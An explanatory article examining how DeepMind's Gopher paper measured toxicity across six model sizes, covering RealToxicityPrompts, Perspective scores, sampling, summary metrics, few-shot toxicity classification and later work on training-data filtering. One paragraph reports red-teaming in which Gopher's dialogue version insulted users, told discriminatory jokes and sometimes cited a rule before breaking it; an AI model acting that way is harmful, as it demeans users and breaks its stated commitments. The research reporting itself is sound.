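# Toxicity and model size in DeepMind's Gopher paper

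## How the Gopher paper measured toxicity

Gopher is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, which the AI laboratory DeepMind described in December 2021. It has 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepMind also trained five smaller models to study the effects of size, including whether larger models write more toxic text. Average toxicity rose with size when the models continued an opening that was already toxic, but not when the opening was non-toxic or when they wrote without one.

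The reliability of the Gopher paper's result on toxicity and model size depends on how it measured toxicity. The paper used sentence openings from the web as prompts and relied on a commercial classifier for all the scoring.

### The six models

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) call the models in *Scaling Language Models* the Gopher family. The models range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and all are Transformers, the neural-network design behind most large language models. DeepMind trained each one on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same English collection, MassiveText. That is only 12.8% of the collection, so DeepMind set the share drawn from each source: 48% from its own crawl of web pages, 27% from books, 10% from news, 10% from an older web collection called C4, and the rest from code and Wikipedia.

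Keeping the training text constant matters a great deal when comparing toxicity across model sizes. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, and trained one version further on very toxic web pages and another on very mild ones. They gave both versions the same non-toxic openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. The version trained on toxic pages produced at least one toxic continuation for 77% of the openings, compared with 23% for the other. If Gopher and its smaller counterparts had been trained on different text, a difference that large could have hidden any effect of size.

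"Size" needs a small qualification here. With the number of tokens fixed, a larger model also takes more computation to train, so the comparison captures parameters and computation together. Some training settings also changed along the way:

| Model | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate | Parameter format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.25 million | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 32-bit |
| 117M | 0.25 million | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 32-bit |
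| 417M | 0.25 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32-bit |
| 1.4B | 0.25 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32-bit |
| 7.1B | 2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 16-bit |
| 280B (Gopher) | 3 million, later 6 million | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 16-bit |

A batch is the text a model processes before each update to its parameters, and the learning rate scales that update. Dividing 300 billion tokens by the batch size gives roughly 1.2 million updates for the 1.4B model and no more than about 100,000 for Gopher. Researchers ordinarily adjust both settings to model size, and using the same values for every model would probably have made the comparison worse.

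The number format is more of a problem. Rae and colleagues later found that many updates were too small to change 16-bit parameters. In their test on a 417M model, the 16-bit version did worse than the 32-bit one, even with a rounding method meant to fix this. So the two largest models are probably somewhat weaker than they could have been. The paper includes no test of how this affects toxicity.

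Between the 1.4B and 7.1B models, the batch size grows eightfold, the number format changes, and the cap on the size of the gradient (the signal that drives each update) drops from 1 to 0.25. If the toxicity trend changes between these two models, size is only one possible explanation. DeepMind also had the resources to train Gopher only once, so there is no way to know how much a second run would have differed.

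### What these models do with an opening

DeepMind trained the models only to predict the next token from all the tokens before it. To write, a model draws a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. The starting text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation.

That task doesn't reward a model for answering questions or being polite. When the researchers gave Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?", one run produced a first-person account of lying awake at night, and another moved on to the Golden Globes and a list of films to see. Developers now train chat assistants further after this stage, rewarding helpful answers and discouraging harmful ones. The Gopher models had no such training. DeepMind kept Gopher for its own research, and the model's documentation warns against building applications on it without further safety work.

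DeepMind had also deliberately left toxic text in MassiveText, although it removed web pages that Google's SafeSearch filter flagged as explicit. One reason was that a model needs to be trained on toxic text to recognise it, an ability the paper tested separately on labelled online comments. The other reason came from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study that shares seven of its ten authors with the Gopher paper. It found that filtering training text by toxicity score made a model worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

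Rude comments on the web often continue rudely, and a model that predicts web text well ought to reflect that. More toxicity after a toxic prompt may therefore be a sign of better prediction, even if the output would be unwelcome in a product.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a dataset built by Gehman and colleagues. They took a large corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, split it into sentences and kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long. Perspective API, the classifier described below, gave each sentence a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The researchers then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. A random draw would have produced few toxic sentences, since only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or more.

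Finally, the researchers split each sentence at the middle word and scored each half separately for toxicity. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, became the prompt. They call a prompt toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or higher, but only 21,744 prompts did, while 77,272 scored lower. The toxicity is usually in only one half of the sentence. At least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, more than a third, are therefore the beginnings of sentences that score as toxic when complete. These prompts differ from ordinary sentence openings, even if they look similar. Gehman and colleagues found that some prompts led every model they tried to produce highly toxic text. The innocuous prompts in that group tended to contain an opening quotation mark or stop partway through a stock phrase, such as one beginning "full of".

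RTP is best thought of as a stress test. Its four even bands show how a model responds as prompts become more toxic, but they don't show how often a model would write something toxic in everyday use.

### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and is due to close on 31 December 2026. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, explains that the API scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The Gopher paper adopts this definition and adds that judgements of toxicity are subjective and depend on setting and culture.

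A Perspective score is closer to an estimate of how many readers would find a text toxic than a measure of how bad the text is. A passage of Perspective's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Welbl and colleagues likewise note that a score of 0.7 means the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not necessarily that the toxicity is more severe. A trite insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that readers disagree about.

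Likewise, if one model has a higher average score than another, readers are more likely to find its text toxic, but the scores don't measure whether its toxic passages are also more severe.

### Drawing text from the models

For efficiency, Rae and colleagues used 10% of the RTP prompts, about 10,000. Each model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 100 tokens long. Perspective scored each continuation without the prompt, so one that agrees with a toxic prompt in mild words can score low. Each model also generated 25,000 unprompted samples, for a total of about 275,000 texts per model.

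These samples are longer than those in the original RTP procedure, which stopped after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues had found two problems with samples that short. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge toxicity, and a hard stop can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which the classifier then flags as toxic. The Gopher researchers therefore allowed more text and dropped any unfinished sentence at the end. This seems a clear improvement, and Welbl and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns at both lengths, but because the method changed, the Gopher figures should not be ranked together with those from 2020.

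Tokens were chosen by nucleus sampling, a rule that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and most of those probabilities are tiny. But the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens have enough combined probability that plain random sampling picks one of them fairly often, and the text soon stops making sense. Always searching for the most probable text leads to repetition instead.

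Nucleus sampling sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest set V⁽ᵖ⁾ whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p:

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p$$

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from that set. The Gopher paper set p = 0.9 for all six models. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two add up to only 0.80, so the method also keeps the third, which brings the sum to 0.95. It discards the fourth and rescales the others to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

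The size of the set changes from word to word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts "2 + 2 =", after which a single token is enough, with "I enjoy eating", after which 50 or more foods may qualify. Under this rule, an offensive word appears only if the model ranks it among the likely next words. The toxicity scores measure only text generated this way, so they leave out rare toxic text that would have come from the discarded words.

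### Three ways to summarise the scores

Take N prompts, and let sᵢⱼ be the Perspective score of the j-th continuation of prompt i. The simplest summary is the mean score:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{25N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{25} s_{ij}$$

The researchers sorted the prompts into bands of toxicity and looked at the average within each band, which shows how a model's output changes as the prompts get worse. The other two measures come from Gehman and colleagues. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt and averages over prompts:

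$$\text{expected maximum} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more:

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Unprompted text has no prompts to group samples by, so both measures are calculated over sets of 25 samples from the model's pool. In their own unprompted tests, Gehman and colleagues drew 1,000 such sets at random from the pool and averaged the maximum toxicity scores.

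These measures can rank two models' outputs in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers a prompt with 24 continuations that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.6. Its mean is 0.12, its maximum is 0.6, and the prompt counts as toxic. A second model scores 0.45 on all 25 continuations. Its mean is nearly four times as high, but its maximum is lower and the prompt does not count as toxic.

Gehman and colleagues describe toxicity probability as showing how frequently a model generates toxicity. That is a little generous, because it counts prompts and ignores how many of the 25 continuations were toxic. It also saturates. If each continuation of a prompt is toxic with independent probability q, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

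$$1-(1-q)^{25}$$

If each continuation independently has probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of 25 is toxic is about 0.88 at q = 0.08 and 0.99 at q = 0.16. One model could therefore write toxic text twice as often as another and score only slightly higher. The measure is much more sensitive at low rates, rising from 0.22 to 0.40 when q goes from 0.01 to 0.02. This makes it better for comparing models on unprompted text, where toxicity is rare, than after toxic prompts, where all six models scored high. Expected maximum toxicity has a milder version of the same problem, since it cannot exceed 1 and uses only the highest of every 25 scores.

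Real prompts also differ in how often they lead to toxic text, so the average rate alone doesn't determine the toxicity probability. Suppose half the prompts never lead to toxic text and the other half do so with q = 0.16. The average rate is 0.08, as in the first case above, but the toxicity probability is about 0.49 instead of 0.88. Two models with the same average rate can differ that much because one produces its toxic text on fewer prompts.

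## How toxic the generated text was at each model size

Rae and colleagues found that all six models wrote more toxic text, on average, as the RTP prompts went from the mildest band to the most toxic. The increase was steeper in larger models, up to about 7.1 billion parameters. Beyond that, extra size made little difference, even though Gopher has about forty times as many parameters as the 7.1B model.

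The continuations almost always scored lower for toxicity than their prompts. Larger models came closer to matching the toxicity of a toxic prompt, but on average they did not exceed it.

### One prompt, six continuations

Rae and colleagues print one continuation from each model for the same prompt, half a sentence that calls an American politician racist and sexist and has a toxicity score of 0.86. The 44M model went off topic immediately and produced muddled campaign news (0.10). The 117M model wrote something like a flattering celebrity biography (0.12). The 417M model added two more insults and then drifted into health-care policy (0.30). The 1.4B model continued the name-calling but aimed most of it at a second politician (0.59), and the 7.1B model added more accusations before rambling about a podcast (0.45). Only Gopher's continuation reads like a person finishing the thought. Gopher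 added many accusations, argued for them and ended by condemning the politician's supporters as well (0.67).

These scores come from one sample per model for a single prompt, and the 1.4B model scored higher than the 7.1B model, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But they suggest why the small models score lower on average. A 44M model can't stay on any subject for a paragraph, so its low toxicity here seems to come more from incoherence than from avoiding toxic language.

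Rae and colleagues call the larger models more "faithful" to the toxicity of their input. It is harder to tell whether this makes them better predictors of real web text. In the human-written sentences behind RTP, Gehman and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the toxicity of the two halves (r = −0.08), so a toxic first half did not usually come with a toxic second half. These sentences are not quite a fair test of the models, though, because RTP contains so many mild openings with toxic endings. In ordinary web text, the two halves probably match in toxicity more often.

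### The worst of 25 continuations

The rise in toxicity with model size is much harder to see in the two measures based on the most toxic of 25 samples. The bottom two rows of the table below show comparison models trained on other text.

| Model | Toxic prompts: expected max. toxicity | Toxic prompts: toxicity probability | Non-toxic prompts: expected max. toxicity | Non-toxic prompts: toxicity probability | No prompt: expected max. toxicity | No prompt: toxicity probability |
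|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 117M | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 417M | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 7.1B | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 280B (Gopher) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1.4B trained on C4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
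| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Rae and colleagues see no clear trend with model size when the models are given prompts. After toxic prompts, both measures rise from 44M to 417M parameters and then stay roughly flat. After non-toxic prompts, they also rise at first but then fall back to about their starting levels.

This is compatible with a rising average, because toxicity probability saturates. Suppose that 15% of toxic prompts never lead a model to toxic text, and that each continuation of the other 85% has a 0.2 chance of being toxic. The toxicity probability is then about 0.85. It stays at about 0.85 if the 0.2 doubles to 0.4, although the model now writes twice as much toxic text. The 44M model already scores 0.85, so the measure had little room to rise. The table also groups together all prompts with toxicity of 0.5 or more, while the averages separate the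 most toxic prompts from the moderately toxic ones.

The averages are a better guide to how often a model writes toxic text after a toxic prompt. The worst-of-25 measures are more relevant to whether a model will produce anything toxic if people keep trying, and on those measures the smallest model is nearly as bad as the largest.

The values in all six columns of the table fall between the 1.4B and 7.1B models, and none falls further from 7.1B to Gopher. This pattern deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The largest drop is in the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts, from 0.44 to 0.36. A 10% sample of RTP should contain about 7,700 non-toxic prompts, so luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

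But DeepMind also changed several training settings between these two models, so size may have little to do with the drop. The changed settings may also explain why the averages level off near 7.1B. A second 7.1B model trained with the smaller models' settings would help settle this, but Rae and colleagues don't report one.

### Text written without a prompt

The models rarely wrote anything toxic without a prompt, and the larger ones were no more toxic than the smaller ones. The mean toxicity score was 0.079 for the three smallest models, 0.078 at 1.4B, 0.072 at 7.1B and 0.075 for Gopher, compared with 0.098 for the training text. About 8 in 1,000 samples of training text scored above 0.5, compared with 6 in 1,000 texts from the three smallest models and 4 in 1,000 from the two largest. Rae and colleagues conclude that the models do not amplify the toxicity of their training text when unprompted.

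Nucleus sampling may make the models look less toxic than they are by leaving out some rare toxic text. The average for the training data also includes code from GitHub, which, along with books, had the highest toxicity scores of the sources in MassiveText. Rae and colleagues suspect that the high scores for code partly reflect the classifier's uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of text.

They also write that both worst-of-25 measures decrease with scale for unprompted text, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Almost all of the decrease occurs between 1.4B and 7.1B. Expected maximum toxicity is flat at about 0.36 over the four smaller models, drops to 0.30 at 7.1B, and rises to 0.33 for Gopher.

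The unprompted figures are also slightly inconsistent with each other. If 0.4% of Gopher's texts are toxic, a random set of 25 should contain at least one toxic text about 10% of the time, but the paper reports 15%. The reported figures for the other five models are also higher than expected, so the comparison between sizes probably still holds. Rae and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch. They may have used different samples for the two calculations, or scored them at different times.

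### The effect of training text

To see how much the training text matters, Rae and colleagues ran the same tests on a 1.4B model that DeepMind trained on C4 instead of MassiveText, and on OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The C4 model scored lower than the 1.4B MassiveText model in every column of the table. After toxic prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.70, the same as the 44M model's. GPT-2 scored highest of all eight models in every column.

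Rae and colleagues conclude that how the dataset is built probably matters more than scale. The evidence is strong for unprompted text, where the toxicity probability varies only between 0.13 and 0.20 across the whole Gopher family, but between 0.12 and 0.42 across the three models with about 1.5 billion parameters. It is much weaker for text generated after toxic prompts, where all eight models score between 0.85 and 0.92. The comparison with GPT-2 also isolates the effect of the data less well than the comparison with the C4 model, because OpenAI built GPT-2 separately and it differs in more than its data.

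The C4 model was trained only on web pages, not on the books that scored so high for toxicity in MassiveText. This may partly explain its lower scores, although the paper includes no test of which sources were responsible.

Shao, Wang and colleagues, in *Detoxification for LLM*, have since proposed using a language model to find toxic passages in the raw training text and rewrite them while keeping the meaning. Rewriting might avoid some of the damage that Welbl and colleagues found when they filtered out toxic documents.

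### With a polite assistant prompt

Toxicity no longer rose with model size when Rae and colleagues prompted the models to act as a polite assistant. They placed a dialogue prompt of about 800 tokens before each exchange. The prompt describes an AI called Gopher, built to be "respectful, polite and inclusive", then gives a sample conversation in which the assistant answers questions and declines to give political opinions.

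The researchers took RTP sentences containing a question mark and cut off everything after it. They selected 500 of these questions from each of the four toxicity bands. They used each of the 2,000 questions as the user's message, and each model wrote 25 replies to each one.

From 117M parameters upwards, replies tended to become slightly less toxic as the models grew, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues separately analysed prompts with toxicity scores above 0.66, using the 44M model as the baseline. Toxicity rose above that baseline as the models grew when the dialogue prompt was absent, but stayed at roughly the same level when it was included.

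The paper contrasts these results with a "monotonic increase in continuation toxicity with model scale" in the "unprompted setting". Here "unprompted" means without the dialogue prompt. The models were still continuing RTP openings, and when they had no opening, toxicity did not rise with size. "Monotonic" is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the rise levels off near 7.1B, unless it only means that toxicity never falls as models get larger.

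Rae and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models are better at taking the instructions in the prompt into account. This would fit the rest of the results, since the same ability that lets a large model match the tone of an insult would also let it match that of a courteous assistant.

The experiment can't establish that, however, because more than the instructions changed. A plain RTP continuation continues in the voice of whoever wrote the toxic opening, while a dialogue reply comes from a different speaker. People often answer rude questions civilly, so the dialogue format alone could lower the toxicity scores. The dialogue setup also used a stricter sampling threshold, p = 0.8 instead of 0.9, which excludes more of the unlikely words. A dialogue prompt that didn't mention politeness would have been a useful control.

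Askell and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic RTP prompts, and scored the output with an open-source classifier instead of Perspective. Their own prompt, fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, lowered toxicity after both kinds of RTP prompt. After toxic ones, the reduction grew with model size and became pronounced at about 12 billion parameters. They got similar results without the prompt by training a model to imitate its own prompted behaviour. Rae and colleagues take the agreement with their own results as a sign that the effect holds across models and classifiers.

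The two studies disagree about non-toxic openings. In Askell and colleagues' study, larger models without the assistant prompt generated steadily more toxic text after both toxic and non-toxic openings. The Gopher family shows no such rise after non-toxic openings. The studies used different training text, classifiers and sampling, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

A polite prompt is also easy to defeat. Rae and colleagues describe parallel work by Perez and colleagues, who used Gopher to generate hostile questions for its own dialogue version. The replies included insults to the user and discriminatory jokes from the training text. Some replies mentioned the rule against a behaviour and then broke it.

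### Other model families

Other researchers have also found that more toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a Google model's continuations closely followed that of its prompts, and that even mild prompts were very likely to yield at least one toxic continuation among 25. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that toxicity also rose with prompt toxicity for both GLM-130B and OpenAI's GPT-3. The GLM-130B team scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective scores seemed to rise with length, so long outputs can't explain the increase.

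The evidence on size is more mixed. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that toxicity rose smoothly with size, and cited the Gopher result as a sign that the pattern may be general. But they used the same models as Askell and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. They tested models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters and found that large ones were about as toxic as small ones trained on the same text. The worst-of-25 measures for the Gopher family show a similar result, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems.

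DeepMind's next large model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher on nearly every task. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared 25,000 unprompted texts from each model and found little difference, with mean toxicity scores of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. This supports the earlier result for unprompted text but doesn't show how the models respond to toxic prompts. The original Gopher paper reported a mean of 0.075 for Gopher, so differences of a few thousandths between publications mean very little.

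In Meta's LLaMA models, toxicity rose noticeably only at the largest size. *LLaMA* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports average RTP scores of 0.106, 0.104 and 0.107 at 7B, 13B and 33B, and 0.128 at 65B. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully lowered the three smaller models' scores but raised the 65B model's to 0.141. This doesn't fit well with the idea that larger models are simply better at following polite instructions. A one-line request is a much weaker prompt than 800 tokens of example conversation, but the result suggests that the dialogue finding depends on the details of the prompt.

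Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran the closest match to the Gopher experiment in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They tested Pythia, a set of models trained on the same text and with the same settings, on longer prompts averaging about 400 tokens. Average toxicity rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Models above 1 billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the 70M model, while the gap between 2.8B and 12B was no more than 0.1. Pythia's toxicity levelled off without a change in settings, which is some reassurance that the plateau in the Gopher family isn't just a by-product of DeepMind's change of settings at 7.1B.

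Across base models from different families, by contrast, Jain and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and toxicity (r = 0.015). Touvron and colleagues had suggested as much after comparing the published results for Gopher and Chinchilla. Model size therefore seems to affect toxicity only within a family, if at all.

Safety training weakens the link between the toxicity of a prompt and the toxicity of its continuation. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.65 for base models, which are trained only to predict text. For models trained on human or AI preferences, it was 0.49 overall and 0.16 among highly toxic prompts. These models largely stopped copying the tone of the worst prompts. Size had no consistent effect on them. From 7B to 70B, average toxicity fell and then rose in Llama 2-Chat, and rose and then fell in another family, Tulu 2, though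 all of these differences were small.

More recent studies agree that further training helps, but they differ on how much toxicity remains. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports fairly low toxicity in most of the models tested, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts still drew toxic output from every model, though much less from those that were explicitly fine-tuned.

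*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four instruction-tuned models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written prompts about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of each model's outputs were toxic. The smallest model, a 3B version of Llama, had the lowest rate, but the larger models come from other Llama releases or a different developer, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

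## How well models of each size recognised toxic comments

Gopher was moderately good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, while the smaller models in the family did no better than guessing. Rae and colleagues use this result to argue for leaving toxic text in the training data, and later experiments partly support that argument.

### The test

The comments came from CivilComments, a dataset introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019). It contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, which crowd workers rated for toxicity under the same guidelines as Perspective's training data. About 8% count as toxic. For 450,000 of the comments, the raters also noted any mention of a gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or disability.

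Rae and colleagues used few-shot classification, putting labelled examples in the prompt and doing no further training. Each example consisted of a comment, a question about whether it contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and a yes or no answer. A prompt contained up to 20 examples, drawn at random but balanced between toxic and non-toxic. It ended with a new comment and the same question, with the answer left blank.

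The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" a probability of 0.28, the score is 0.3. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.60, which the model assigns to all other tokens.

Each model scored 10,000 comments that it had not seen as examples. The researchers summarised the scores with AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, the toxic comment scores higher in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

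Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that labels too many comments toxic, perhaps because half of its examples were toxic, doesn't get a lower AUC as long as it still ranks the comments correctly.

### Results by size

With 20 examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, while the smaller models scored around 0.5 or below. Rae and colleagues list identifying toxic language among the areas that gained most from scale.

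The gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test comments, since the standard error of Gopher's AUC would be only about 0.01 if 8% of the 10,000 comments were toxic. The choice of examples for the prompt may matter more. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) reports that few-shot results varied a lot with the examples used. In that study PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, reached AUCs between 0.70 and 0.81 on seven attributes of unhealthy comments, such as hostility and sarcasm. On many of these attributes it came close to or beat BERT, a much smaller model that had been fine-tuned on the task. Gopher's AUC of 0.76 falls within PaLM's range, though it was measured on a different dataset.

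An AUC of 0.76 is also too low for moderating a forum. Suppose the scores of toxic and harmless comments both follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that catches half of the toxic comments would then also flag about 16% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 comments, of which 800 were toxic, that would mean about 400 correct flags and 1,500 false alarms. Rae and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective, taken from its own documentation. Under the same assumptions, an AUC that high would reduce the false alarms to about 40. They acknowledge that Gopher performs well below classifiers trained specifically for the task.

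Gopher could probably have done somewhat better, since the researchers did not optimise the template or the examples. The question they asked the model also differs slightly from the raters' definition, which includes whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion.

The smaller models' near-chance scores are harder to interpret, because a model can fail this test if it knows little about toxic language or if it can't use the examples in a prompt. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on labelled examples, and it scored between 84 and 91 out of 100 on four tests of offensive or hateful text. The tests were different, but a model of that size can clearly learn to recognise toxicity. Some of Gopher's advantage may therefore come from being better at using the examples in a prompt.

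### Errors about particular groups

Rae and colleagues also checked whether Gopher misjudged comments about particular groups of people. They gave the 280B model 20 examples and tested it on 10,000 comments with identity labels, using three versions of AUC from Borkan and colleagues. In the metric names below, "background" means comments that don't mention the group, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

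| Measure | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | About the group | The model takes harmless comments about the group for toxic |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | About the group | Background | The model misses toxic comments about the group |

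If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions Muslims, the ranking among those comments doesn't change, so the subgroup AUC stays the same. But some harmless comments that mention Muslims now score higher than toxic comments that don't, so the BPSN AUC falls.

Gopher had a low BPSN AUC for Muslims, so it tended to mistake harmless text about them for toxic text. It had a low BNSP AUC for atheists, so it tended to miss toxic text about them. The caption of the paper's chart swaps the meanings of the two metrics, but the main text and Borkan and colleagues' definitions support the reading here.

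One likely cause is that people often mention some groups to attack them. In CivilComments, 28% of the comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Borkan and colleagues warn that classifiers tend to learn the simplest associations that predict the labels, including the association between a group's name and toxicity. Gopher saw only 20 labelled comments, so it probably learned most of its associations from MassiveText.

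The results for rarely mentioned groups are uncertain. Only 2,499 of the 450,000 comments with identity labels are about transgender people, and about a fifth of those are toxic. A random sample of 10,000 would contain around 56 such comments, 12 of them toxic. Rae and colleagues may have had some more, because they counted any comment with an identity score above zero. They tested only the largest model for these biases, so their results don't show whether the biases grow or shrink with size.

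### The case for keeping toxic text in the training data

Rae and colleagues argue that many harms, including toxicity, may be better reduced after pretraining than by filtering the training data. One reason they give is that an application may use the same language model both to write text, which should not be toxic, and to judge whether text is acceptable, which requires familiarity with toxic language. Developers can fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task, whereas filtering the training data changes both copies.

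The paper gives other reasons for addressing toxicity after pretraining. Training a large model is expensive and happens rarely, so a mistake in the filter is slow to correct. The right behaviour also depends on the use, so a translation system may need to preserve an insult to be accurate. But the paper adds that the claim is empirical. If fixes after pretraining don't work in practice, the problem stays until someone trains a new model.

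The correlation between writing and recognising toxic text in the Gopher family is weak evidence that the two abilities are linked. It rests on only six models, and larger models did better at most things. Gopher improved on the best smaller model in about 90% of the paper's 152 tasks. The toxicity of generated text also levels off near 7.1B parameters, while recognition keeps improving up to 280B. Most importantly, DeepMind trained all six models on the same mixture of text, so comparing them can't show what would happen with less toxic text in it.

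### Experiments that vary the toxic text

Longpre and colleagues varied the toxicity of the training data by using Perspective to remove documents above a chosen toxicity score. They trained 1.5B models on what remained, then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. Models trained with an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at identifying toxic text on every test set.

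Filtering also leaves less text to train on, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the inverse filter removed text too, yet improved the results. The effect on recognition was fairly small, however. When the researchers left out books, one of the most toxic sources in their data, recognition fell by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%. A developer who can fine-tune a classifier may not lose much by filtering.

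In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for its toxic content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. Detection of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose.

The models trained on 4chan posts wrote more toxic text at first, but were easier to detoxify. The table shows average Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for text written after ToxiGen and RTP prompts. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. While a model writes, steering shifts its internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity.

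| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean data | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

This is the best direct evidence for Rae and colleagues' position. With every treatment in the table, the model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained without it. For steering, the benefit peaked at around 10% and shrank beyond that.

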